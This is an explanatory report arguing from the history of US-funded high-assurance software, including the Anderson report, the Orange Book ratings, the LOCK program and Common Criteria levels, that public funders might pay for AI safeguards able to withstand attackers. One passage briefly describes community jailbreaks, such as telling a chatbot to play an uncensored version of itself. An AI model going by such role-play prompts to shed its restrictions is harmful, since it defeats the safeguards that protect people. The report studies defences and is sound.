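# Government-funded high-assurance software as a precedent for AI safeguards that withstand attackers

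## What is the argument from high-assurance software to AI safeguards?

High-assurance software comes with evidence strong enough for people to rely on it while skilled, well-funded attackers try to break it. Governments, above all the US Defense Department, have tried to obtain such software for about fifty years, because armies and intelligence agencies needed it and most commercial buyers would not pay for it. AI developers now face a related problem, because some users try to defeat their safeguards. Safeguards are any measures meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting what a system can access. The argument is that if public funds once produced software that withstood attackers, then perhaps someone other than the AI companies' customers should pay for safeguards that can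 do the same.

### Assurance and features

Login screens and content filters are security features, and anyone can see that they exist. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a feature does its job and keeps doing it under attack. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several official definitions of *security assurance*. One of them requires "sufficient resistance to intentional penetration" in addition to correct function and protection against honest mistakes.

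The two can differ greatly, as *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) explains from the history of military computing. Defense customers wanted one computer to hold both secret and unclassified files. The basic rule was that a program running at the secret level could read an unclassified file but never write to one, so that secret information would not pass to the unclassified level. Developers built several systems that enforced this rule, but experimenters soon got around it. A secret-level program could rename a file, or change the amount of free disk space, in a pattern that an unclassified program could watch and decode. Engineers call such a path a covert channel. Customers could easily confirm that a system had the rule, but they could not tell whether it had covert channels.

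### The attacker with an account

Assurance is always relative to an attacker model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can already do. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force by a panel of ten specialists, contains an influential early model. It assumes a malicious user who already has a legitimate account and can write and run any program. Until then, the main defense had been a barrier around the machine and a set of users who all held the same clearance. The panel assumed this attacker because the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share a machine through time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once. The alternatives were separate computers or a top clearance for everybody, and the panel thought that solving the problem might cut the cost of running systems with classified data by 20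 to 40 percent.

Commercial systems of the day failed against this attacker, and Anderson's explanation is partly economic. Designers had assumed a benign environment in which violations were accidental, because deliberate attacks seemed unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of the customers were. Their controls limited the effects of errors but did little else. Anderson saw little chance of fixing this later and held that security had to be in the design from the start, because local patches could not make up for the lack of a consistent set of underlying principles.

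### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The panel's solution was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list is like a table with users and programs in the rows, files and devices in the columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

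Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, so that nothing can bypass it. It must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can alter it does not need to bypass it. And it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

The report applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a reference monitor of a kind. But to read a file or use a device, the program had to call the operating system, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many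 to analyze completely. The system was also open to tampering, and several teams had already broken in.

The same example illustrates the trusted computing base, which is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system to be secure. It includes any code that runs with the checks off, whether or not the programmers thought of it as security code. A smaller trusted computing base leaves less code to examine and fewer places where a mistake could break the system's security. The Orange Book, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for rating computer security, directed evaluators to the trusted computing base of each product. Microkernels go furthest in making it small. A microkernel is a very small operating-system core that separates programs from one another and leaves most other services outside itself. The best-known verified example is seL4.

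### Testing and proof

Anderson had little faith in testing a system by hiring experts to attack it. The panel called these experts tiger teams, though they are now usually called red teams. Their attacks can reveal flaws, but a failed attack doesn't show that the system is secure, since a better team might have succeeded. At the time, this limitation made little practical difference because every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded.

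Ordinary testing has the same weakness. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that a single test run follows one path through a program, while the number of possible paths grows at least exponentially with the size of the code. Deployed software often contains defects in lines that the tests ran, but not in a way that exposed the defects.

In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do, and then constructs a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A computer checks the proof. The proof applies to every input the specification covers, including those no tester would think of.

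A 2011 experiment on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, illustrates the difference. The French public research institute INRIA had built a compiler called CompCert and proved most of its internal steps correct. Researchers compiled randomly generated programs with CompCert and several mainstream compilers and compared the results. According to the National Academies, they found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream compilers and a handful in CompCert, all in a part that INRIA had not verified. They found none in the verified parts despite spending about six years of processor time looking. The experiment used random tests rather than attacks, so it is more direct evidence about correctness than about security, but removing bugs also removes flaws that attackers could exploit.

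A proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. The National Academies give the example of a service specified to read a line of input and execute it. Even if the service were proven to meet that specification, it would run whatever an attacker typed. Similarly, a correct implementation of an encryption method may leak its key through the time it takes to run if the specification left timing out. Aviation suggests that much of the danger comes from flawed specifications. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. The requirements were at fault, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor.

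### Product-grade and adversarial-grade

The Internet Worm of 1988 spread in part through a flaw in fingerd, a small network service that accepted input longer than the memory set aside for it. The National Academies write that in normal use this rarely caused anything worse than a mysterious crash. Then someone wrote input that exploited the flaw, and much of the early internet went down.

The fingerd program was product-grade, meaning good enough for ordinary users and typical misuse, which is the level that commercial customers usually reward. It was not adversarial-grade, meaning able to withstand a capable attacker who searches for the worst case.

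Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 10,000, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 attempts, 63% for 10,000, and 99.995% for 100,000. The developer could truthfully report a success rate of 99.99% in all three cases.

To reduce the chance of any failure in 100,000 attempts to 1%, the developer would need a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by random testing would take roughly 30 million attempts without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby argue more generally that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not provide that much.

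Real attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, because they can vary the attempt that came closest and share what works. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* describes how online communities converged on a few effective jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), such as telling a chatbot to play an uncensored version of itself. OpenAI patched many of them, but new variants kept appearing, although breaking these systems has since become much harder. The formula also leaves out that defenders can learn, for example by blocking an account after its fiftieth suspicious request.

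### The argument in five premises

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from partial versions, and the fifth premise is really the conclusion.

1. Commercial buyers reward only product-grade security.
2. Public money produced the tier above it.
3. That tier resisted attackers.
4. AI safeguards are like secure software in the relevant respects.
5. So funders outside the market, such as governments and philanthropies, should pay for adversarial-grade safeguards.

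The reasoning behind premise 1 goes back at least to *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990), which advised organizations to install a protection when it costs less than the loss they expect without it. Lampson observed that very high levels of defense fail this test for most organizations, with the exception of the national security community, which was willing to pay for them. An organization that follows this rule counts its own losses. It has no commercial reason to count harm to strangers, which is what people mostly fear from the misuse of AI. Lampson also observed that customers tend not to demand a protection that no vendor offers, but tend to want it soon after one does. This complicates the premise, because weak demand may partly reflect weak supply.

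The closest thing to premises 2 and 3 in an AI context comes from a public funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals offers £20 million for software with machine-checked proofs of its security, plus a red team to attack the results. As evidence that the approach can work, it cites HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that put formally verified software into vehicles and had red teams attack it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind the wider program, is more cautious. It says that HACMS showed this was possible in principle, but that the effort of proof scaled poorly with system size, which AI tools might now change. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), by program director David Dalrymple, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

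Defenders today must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws. ARIA attributes this imbalance to how people build software and disputes the common assumption that it is inevitable. If engineers prove that a program stays within its specified behavior, an attacker working purely through code has no flaws left to find. Most of the targets in the call are conventional software, including the software stack that runs AI models. For the argument to apply to AI safeguards in general, premise 4 must also cover whether a model will refuse a dangerous request.

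An attacker with a chatbot account resembles Anderson's malicious user, who has legitimate access and can submit anything. Greater capability doesn't seem to make AI systems more resistant to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, pointed to superhuman game-playing systems that were still highly vulnerable to attack, and warned that worst-case performance might keep lagging behind average performance. In a working draft on security policy, ekr (2026) writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage.

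The comparison is more contested on the defender's side. Bloomfield and Rushby want to apply the methods of critical systems to AI, for instance by surrounding a weakly assured component with a strongly assured "guard" that checks its behavior as it runs. They also concede that verification has usually relied on engineers understanding how a system works in every circumstance, and that engineers seldom understand learned systems this well. Their argument is about engineering and doesn't address who should pay.

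Others support premise 5 on different grounds. In *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, Aaron Dorshow of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that competition keeps AI companies from investing enough in assurance, that philanthropic money is too limited, and that Congress should fund the research. He cites the National Institutes of Health and the Human Genome Project as precedents and does not mention secure operating systems. The New Lines Institute (2026) asks for $1.5 billion of federal investment over five years because it considers machine learning too unreliable for the most sensitive uses. The precedent can also count against the argument. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, draws lessons for AI from sixty years of security standards and testing, and calls that record "at best a partial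 success."

### Three roles for the state

"The government should pay" can mean several things. A state can fund research, as DARPA did with HACMS, and get a working component that people may or may not use. It can buy finished products, which gives vendors a customer. Or it can certify products or mandate a level of security, in which case the seller bears most of the cost. Certification is weaker than a mandate because buyers may ignore a certificate.

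US policy has moved between these roles. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes the government's shift from funding research and system development to evaluating commercial products. Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, saw both periods. Success in one role is weak evidence of success in another. For example, a research program may produce an excellent microkernel while a rating scheme for the same kind of software attracts hardly any vendors.

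Current proposals for AI fall into the same categories. ARI and the New Lines Institute call for research funding. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, proposes using federal purchasing rules, drawing on lessons from cybersecurity procurement. A RAND study of security at frontier AI labs reviewed compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, where oversight bodies had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. Premise 5, read literally, covers only research and purchasing. A philanthropy can take on the research and perhaps some of the purchasing, but it cannot mandate anything.

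## Why did so few products reach the highest US security ratings?

From 1984 to 1998, the US government rated the security of commercial computer products under the Orange Book. It completed 76 evaluations, and only four resulted in the top rating, A1. The scheme's designers had expected vendors to start with a low rating and work up to higher ones, because they thought customers would want the higher-rated products.

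### From building secure systems to rating them

The government originally planned to have secure systems built. In 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to study how to protect classified files on time-shared computers. The Ware Report of 1970 concluded that existing technology could not protect classified information on a machine that people without clearances also used, and that ordinary commercial operating systems were unlikely to help much. According to Lipner, the report's message to the armed services was in effect that they could not have the systems they required.

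According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), Roger Schell, an Air Force major, thought the Ware Report described many problems but offered few solutions. He commissioned the panel that wrote the Anderson Report of 1972. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research program. Lipner reread the report forty years later and was surprised by how little of it concerned the computer industry. The panel assumed that the government would finish the research and ask for proposals, and that capable suppliers would then offer secure systems.

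The Air Force also paid for a mathematical definition of security. The best-known version came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor. Their model bars a program from reading data above its own level ("no read up") and from writing secret data to less classified files ("no write down"). The ban on writing down stops a Trojan horse, a program that does something useful while secretly copying classified data where uncleared users can read it. A system that holds data at several levels and keeps them apart this way is called multilevel secure.

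Schell wanted to enforce the rules with a security kernel, a small core that would implement Anderson's reference monitor. The main attempt, Project Guardian, set out to rebuild Multics around such a kernel. Multics was a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold commercially, and its designers had made security a basic goal. Schell pieced together funding from the Air Force, Honeywell and ARPA (now DARPA). Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully funded the project. By 1976 the funding had collapsed, and the work stopped early in the design phase.

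ARPA kept the research going, and by the late 1970s it was funding at least four secure operating systems, some jointly with other funders. Research contractors built them, and Lipner thinks nobody had yet faced the problem of getting the results into commercial products.

Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and helped change the strategy. The department would now publish criteria, let vendors build products to meet them, and rate the results. Lipner could not establish exactly what prompted the change. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, who co-wrote the Orange Book, gives one reason. Special-purpose military systems were becoming expensive and fragile as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the developers moved on. If security were part of a vendor's normal product, the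 vendor would maintain it. Vendors also disliked this plan less than building to government specifications.

The department opened a computer security center at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981, with Schell as deputy director. The center did not charge vendors for evaluations.

### The classes and what A1 required

A MITRE report proposed that developers choose requirements from a menu to suit each product's intended use. Schell successfully argued for a single ordered scale instead, because procurement officers know how to specify purchases but cannot be expected to compare competing security designs. With a scale, an officer could ask for "B2 or better" and consult a list of rated products.

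The table gives each class's main addition, the example the authors had in mind in their 1982 draft, and the number of evaluations in Lipner's count. Some products appear more than once because the center rated successive versions.

| Class | Main addition | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and control who else may use their files | Unix | 1 |
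| C2 | The system logs security events and ties them to individual users | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "secret," and users cannot switch off the multilevel rules | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS | 28 |
| B2 | The rules cover everything visible outside the trusted computing base, and developers look for covert channels | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon | 6 |
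| B3 | The trusted computing base meets the reference monitor requirements | The Multics redesign from Project Guardian | 5 |
| A1 | Developers specify the design formally and prove that it fits the security policy | SCOMP, a Honeywell system that began in Project Guardian, and three other government projects | 4 |

Division D was for products that failed to qualify for a higher rating. The example for B3 was an unfinished system, and the examples for A1 all came from government programs. Multics was the only established commercial product in the top three classes, so customers could not yet buy the kinds of systems that most of the upper scale described.

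To reach A1, developers had to write a formal model of the security policy, then a formal specification of what each function of the trusted computing base did. They used an approved software tool to help prove that the specification was consistent with the policy. They also had to analyze covert channels formally, show how the code corresponded to the specification, and protect the product from tampering on its way to the customer.

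A1 did not require a proof about the code itself. Early drafts had a further class, A2, that required one, but it was removed in 1983 because it was beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite an estimate from one early project that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code per working day, at a time when there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At four lines a day, a kernel of 10,000 lines would take one person about ten years.

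Specialists disagreed about whether proving the design alone was worthwhile. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading theorem provers, called the practice a "travesty of mathematical proof." They objected that one team could write the code while another wrote and proved a specification, with no evidence that the code matched it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He saw proof mainly as a way to find flaws, and he expected proofs of the design to bring the largest and quickest benefits. He added that by the time anyone had proved everything, the vendor would be several versions ahead.

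### What vendors built and what agencies bought

Staff at the center called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels." They expected vendors to get existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then move on to the serious systems at B2 and above. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, were rated B2 or higher.

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, tried to build an A1 system for its popular VAX computers. It kept the development computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, disconnected from the company network, so that nobody could plant a backdoor. The resulting VAX security kernel did well in a field test, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it had a rating. Lipner, who had worked on the kernel at Digital, attributes the decision to too small a market. IBM built a version of the Xenix operating system to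 the B2 standard, but stopped marketing it and gave it to Walker's new consulting company.

Both companies had already paid for most of the development. They apparently did not expect enough sales to justify even the remaining cost of rating, selling and supporting the products.

Government buyers did not behave as the center had hoped. After Multics received its B2 rating, the Air Force tried to specify "B2 or equivalent" in a purchase. According to Schaefer, the procurement officer refused because only one product qualified, which made the requirement anticompetitive. Agencies could therefore be unable to require a high class when only one vendor had reached it. Other agencies asked for far more than they needed. Many specified A1 for systems whose users all had clearance for nearly everything on the machine, and at least one demanded A2, which did not exist.

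In the late 1980s the center adopted the slogan "C2 by '92." A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use class C2 systems. The center had completed 20 evaluations by the end of 1990, and it completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995 alone. Lipner adds that the policy worked partly because most vendors had put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so agencies had little else to buy.

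But C2 had no multilevel rules, and by the Orange Book's standards, C2 systems were not suitable for users with different clearances. The government had created demand for a class that did not solve its original problem. After the change, no one started a new project aimed at B2 or above, although a few existing products continued to receive ratings.

### What the LOCK program cost and found

The most detailed cost record of an attempt at A1 comes from LOCK, a program that NSA's computer security center started in order to meet or exceed the A1 requirements. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and later spun off the team as Secure Computing Corporation. Development cost about $23 million through 1992. The trusted computing base had about 116,000 lines of code, of which fewer than 1,000 ran with the processor's full privileges. A separate processor made all decisions about access. LOCK still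 ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the hardware vendor's ordinary Unix system.

Smith, who worked on LOCK, could study its costs because federal contractors must account for their hours. Staff charged their time to more than 300 tasks, under a system that government auditors reviewed. Smith sorted the tasks into ordinary development and work done only for high assurance, and senior project members checked the sorting.

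Ordinary development of LOCK's trusted computing base took 64,448 hours. The formal work, which consisted of writing specifications, proving that the design obeyed the policy, and comparing the specifications with some of the code, added 37,581 hours, or 58 percent. High assurance added about 26 percent to the whole software effort, because much of the system lay outside the trusted computing base. Smith thinks 58 percent may overstate the relative increase, because the 64,448 hours leave out some shared effort. But LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation, so reaching A1 would have taken more work.

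Smith also recorded which activity had found each flaw in the multilevel security mechanism. Formal work accounted for 68 percent of these flaws and 47 percent of the hours spent on all the activities compared. Integration and testing accounted for 11 percent of the flaws and 34 percent of the hours. Formal work's share of the flaws would probably have been smaller if the team had done more testing at the start. LOCK was a research program that had put proof ahead of testing, and when the team later wrote systematic tests of the mechanism, they uncovered numerous flaws.

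By the time LOCK was ready, its intended customers had moved from shared mainframes to networks of desktop computers. Smith calls LOCK "a solution looking for a problem." The team found a use for it in passing email between secret and unclassified military networks, which people had often connected by carrying disks between them. Turning LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard took another two years and $9 million. About half of the development effort went into reliability and performance, because the original system had been too unreliable for serious use despite its proofs.

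Smith also reports a study of flaws found in the mail guard over 90 days. Developers, testers and the assurance team together found roughly 205. Only 24 of these, or 12 percent, concerned multilevel security, the property that the formal work addressed (the abstract of Smith's paper gives 14 percent). The assurance team found 39 flaws of all kinds, or 19 percent of the total. Formal specification and proof again uncovered about half of the multilevel security flaws.

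The team's initial proof also didn't cover the mail guard's main function. The guard was meant to pass reviewed messages from a secret network to an unclassified one, which the multilevel security rules forbid, so its software had to bypass those rules. The proof for the first release showed that the system enforced multilevel security except where privileged software, including the guard's, bypassed it. The team extended the formal policy to cover the guard's intended behavior only in later releases.

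Schell disputed the LOCK figures, according to *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013), the notes to a conference talk. He told Smith that they were completely different from those on other A1 projects, notably BLACKER, an NSA-sponsored network security system, and concluded that the LOCK team had not carried out the A1 process correctly. Smith replied that Schell had no documentation to support this and that peer-reviewed publications about LOCK contradicted it.

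Smith has the better evidence because his figures come from audited records, but they describe a single, incomplete project. The team had compared specifications with code for only part of the trusted computing base. Comparing the rest would have cost more, and Smith expects it would have found more flaws. The 58 percent is therefore best read as the cost of one serious attempt rather than a standard markup for high assurance.

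### Slow evaluations or too few buyers?

Schaefer, who was the center's chief scientist, puts much of the blame on the center. The people who wrote the requirements thought they were precise, but often disagreed about what the words meant. Evaluators had to settle each question through a formal interpretation, which could take from weeks to years. Interpretations tended to add requirements, so vendors had to meet a standard that kept changing. Some gave up because their hardware had become obsolete before the evaluation ended.

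Even insiders had trouble predicting ratings. The 1982 draft named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but RACF received the only C1 rating ever given. Lipner recalls that new files could contain remnants of deleted ones, and Schaefer recalls that IBM let customers turn off the security log to gain speed. A kernel that could run beneath several operating systems on IBM mainframes met the structural and proof requirements for A1. Schaefer says it would have received a D because it could not identify the individual using each operating system.

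Evaluation carried no fee, but vendors paid for the staff and documents that evaluators wanted. Vendors seeking an A1 rating also had to work with slow verification tools. Walker complained to MacKenzie and Pottinger that the government had made matters worse by requiring developers to convert these tools to run on Multics just as the rest of the world was leaving shared machines. He also complained that the government then restricted who could use the tools.

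All of this discouraged vendors, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Vendors also complained about C2 evaluations, yet many more went through them once agencies had to buy C2 products. The comparison isn't exact, because the costs and risks were higher at A1, but it suggests that vendors would put up with a bad process if they could expect customers afterwards.

Multilevel systems lacked customers partly because they were hard to use. During the Vietnam War, Pentagon staff worked with an early system called ADEPT-50, which gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in the session and restricted access accordingly. Schaefer remembers users creating files and then being unable to open them. Lipner cites a later Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which a message system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable. Designers could make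 such systems practical by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules. For example, a program that sends documents to printers may have to read top-secret data and also write to the queue for an unclassified printer. But every exempted program must itself be free of flaws, and each exemption weakens what the proof guarantees about the whole system.

Commercial customers, whom the center had expected to want the same controls, did not use them. Schaefer could not persuade even the center's own director or most of its office chiefs to use any commercial product on its list of rated systems.

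Another explanation is that buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the James Anderson of the 1972 report), applied George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to security in a 2001 paper, *Why Information Security Is Hard*. Akerlof's example was used cars, whose sellers know more about their quality than buyers do. Suppose that a secure product costs $1,300 to supply and is worth $1,500 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs $900 and is worth $1,000. If half the products are secure and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $1,250. The secure vendor loses money at that price and leaves the market. Only insecure products remain, although some buyers would have paid $1,400 for a secure one.

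The lemons problem fits the market before the Orange Book, when customers could see security features but not covert channels. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the high ratings failed. A credible public rating is a standard remedy for the lemons problem because buyers can use it to identify the more secure products. Buyers had that information about Multics and SCOMP, and most still bought something else. A rating helps only if the secure product is worth more to the buyer than it costs to supply. For most customers a multilevel system probably was not, since it was expensive, awkward and incompatible with software they already used.

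The main reason was therefore a shortage of buyers, due in large part to the awkward multilevel model. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) likewise attributes the absence of multilevel security from commercial products to high development costs and a small group of users. Slow evaluations made the small market even less attractive.

### Lipner's verdict and the dissenters

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book failed to create a rich supply of high-assurance systems. He gives it more credit for getting vendors to include basic controls such as those in C2, though they might have done so anyway. He thinks the negatives outweigh the positives, partly because the scheme drew researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of multilevel security. Lipner later created Microsoft's secure development process, which took a different approach.

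Schaefer accepts that the evaluation process drove vendors away, but he still thinks the Orange Book's ordered classes were right and prefers them to the Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced them. About twenty years after the Orange Book appeared, he complained that essentially no commercially available system in use offered protection equal to that of Multics, rated B2, or GEMSOS, one of the few products rated A1.

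Schell went further at the 2013 conference, saying that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He and some NSA veterans cited a Multics system at the agency that had run for 20 years without one. Smith answered that he had used Multics systems whose maintainers did fix them over time, and that nobody had shown the unpatched one to be secure. Twenty years without a patch could mean that the system had no serious flaws, or that few people were looking for them, so the anecdote is weak evidence that the high classes withstood skilled attackers.

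### Did the state pay for the high tier?

The US government paid for much of the research. The Defense Department spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research between about 1980 and 2005. Public money supported Multics, SCOMP and LOCK, and the government also paid the evaluators' costs.

The government was much less willing to pay for the later steps. The Air Force did not fund Project Guardian to completion. Secure Computing expected NSA to pay for LOCK's A1 evaluation because LOCK was NSA's project, but Smith recalls that the agency was not "institutionally prepared" to do so. The company was too small to take the risk itself. NSA adopted the mail guard anyway on the strength of its assurance documents, and military sites around the world installed it. The government therefore bought a system built to nearly the top standard, but for a specialized job and without the rating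 it had told vendors to seek.

For general-purpose products, the government mostly left vendors to pay for developing systems that met the high classes, in the hope of later sales. It then required only C2 for the systems its own agencies bought. The record is poor evidence about what large, committed purchases of high-assurance systems would have achieved, because the government never made them. Such purchases might have prevented the VAX kernel's cancellation, but they would not have made the multilevel rules easier to work with.

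## What do Common Criteria levels certify, and who pays for the high ones?

An Orange Book class prescribed both a product's security features and how deeply it was examined. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book, separated the two. Vendors now state what their product protects and against whom, and an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7 indicates how thoroughly a laboratory checked that statement, so a product can earn a high level for a very modest claim. About a third of the certificates issued in 2024 were at EAL5 or above, which is surprising after the failure of the Orange Book's upper classes. Most of those certificates appear to have gone to chips and smart cards.

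### From product to certificate

The vendor first chooses the *target of evaluation*, the part or configuration of the product that the laboratory will examine. It then writes a *security target*, which describes the threats, the functions meant to counter them, and assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy. The vendor can write this document from scratch or base it on a *protection profile*, a reusable set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or passport chips.

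The security target contains functional requirements, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords, and assurance requirements for the evidence that the product meets them. The assurance requirements cover the design documents the vendor must hand over, the tests it must run, and the checks the evaluators must make themselves. Each EAL is a standard package of assurance requirements.

A licensed commercial laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work. In the United States that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) describes the current procedure. A vendor picks one of nine laboratories, and together they decide which features to test and which profiles to use. The laboratory checks the product against those profiles, searches public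 records for known vulnerabilities and tests for them. NIAP officials review the laboratory's report, issue the certificate and add the product to a public list. Agencies must choose from this list when they buy commercial security products for national security systems.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) reports that, according to NIAP officials, evaluations found flaws in nearly every product and led to an average of two or three fixes each. But vendors could also drop a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The committee that sets US policy for national security systems warned that a place on the list of evaluated products meant that a product had met its own security claims, and did not by itself make the product secure.

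### What the levels add

The EAL describes the rigor of development and testing, according to Young's *Common Criteria Evaluations* for students at the University of Texas. The table also includes AVA_VAN, the standard's separate scale for vulnerability analysis, and the number of certificates in 2024, from *CC Statistics 2024* by the Spanish evaluation laboratory jtsec.

| Level | What the name promises | AVA_VAN component included | Certificates in 2024 |
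|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | 1 | 14, including EAL3 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | 2 | 34 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | 2 | Counted with EAL1 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | 3 | 61 |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | 4 | 75 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | 5 | 49 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | 5 | 1 |
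| No EAL | Conforms to a protection profile | Set by the profile | 148 |

At EAL5, developers must describe the design in a semiformal notation, which has fixed rules and defined terms but does not support proof. At EAL6, they must also write a formal mathematical model of the security policy. EAL7 adds formal specifications of the product's interfaces and high-level design, along with proofs that these specifications correspond to each other.

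Neither level requires a proof about the code. Evaluators compare the source code with the design by inspection and testing. The Orange Book's proof requirements for A1 stopped at nearly the same point. Cost is probably why the requirement has not been extended to code, since few vendors attempt EAL7 even as it stands. The proof of the seL4 microkernel does cover the code, which EAL7 does not require.

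AVA_VAN comes closer than the EAL to measuring what this report calls adversarial-grade security. Evaluators search for attacks and score how hard each one is, adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need. Under the general scoring table, an attack scores 18 if it takes an expert (6 points) a month (4), with restricted design information (3), easy access (1) and specialized equipment (4). A product whose easiest attack scores 18 passes AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4, which requires at least 20, and AVA_VAN.5, which requires at least 25. Smart cards have their own version of the table because attackers can take them to a laboratory.

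Vendors can combine a moderate EAL with a higher level on the AVA_VAN scale, and a plus sign marks the addition, as in "EAL4+". A German certificate recorded by sec-certs combines EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 for a smart-meter gateway, which passes household energy data to suppliers and network operators. The gateway had to meet the top level for resistance to attack but only a middle EAL for its documentation. The plus sign can also mark a minor addition, such as a procedure for handling bug reports, so buyers have to look up what was added.

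### A high level with a narrow target

In May 2026, the French scheme certified CombICAO Applet v2.2, a program for identity cards, at EAL5+. According to sec-certs, the vendor added AVA_VAN.5 and stronger security at its development sites. The certificate covers the applet only on one card platform and only when configured as a device for creating electronic signatures. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* listing shows a separate certificate for the same version configured for reading identity documents.

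A signature card stores its holder's secret key and signs a document after the holder enters a PIN. Evaluators are mainly concerned with whether someone with a stolen card, good equipment and plenty of time could extract the key or sign without the PIN. Passing at AVA_VAN.5 is meaningful evidence that this would be very hard.

However, the holder reads the document on a computer, which is outside the target of evaluation. Malware could display one contract and send the card another. The card would sign the second contract as designed, and its certificate would still be accurate. The evaluation also doesn't cover how the authority checked the holder's identity before issuing the card.

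These limits are reasonable for a signature card, which has no control over the computer. Evaluators can also examine a small target in more depth. But the same flexibility helps vendors get a good level cheaply. Securosis' *Is Common Criteria Certification Worth Anything?* points out that a product with a weak profile and a limited target can still earn a high assurance level. Two of the vendors GAO visited had used a profile meant to protect against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. Even a rigorous evaluation against that profile would provide little evidence that a product can withstand skilled attackers.

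### What an evaluation costs

The best-known official figures are twenty years old. Smith reads GAO's 2006 charts as showing that an EAL4 evaluation cost a vendor $150,000 to $350,000 and took 9 to 25 months. Laboratory officials said that preparing the documents took another six months on average. In *The Common Criteria*, Jackson (2007) reported typical figures of $250,000 and two years. Comparable recent figures are hard to find, partly because vendors and laboratories negotiate prices privately. Consumer prices have risen by more than half since 2006, so the old dollar amounts are at best a rough guide to current costs.

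Delay can also weaken security, because customers may have to choose between the certified version of a product and the latest one. A vendor that changes its product must have either the changes validated or the new version evaluated. Ten of the 18 agencies that had bought NIAP-evaluated products told GAO that NIAP's list did not have the most current versions.

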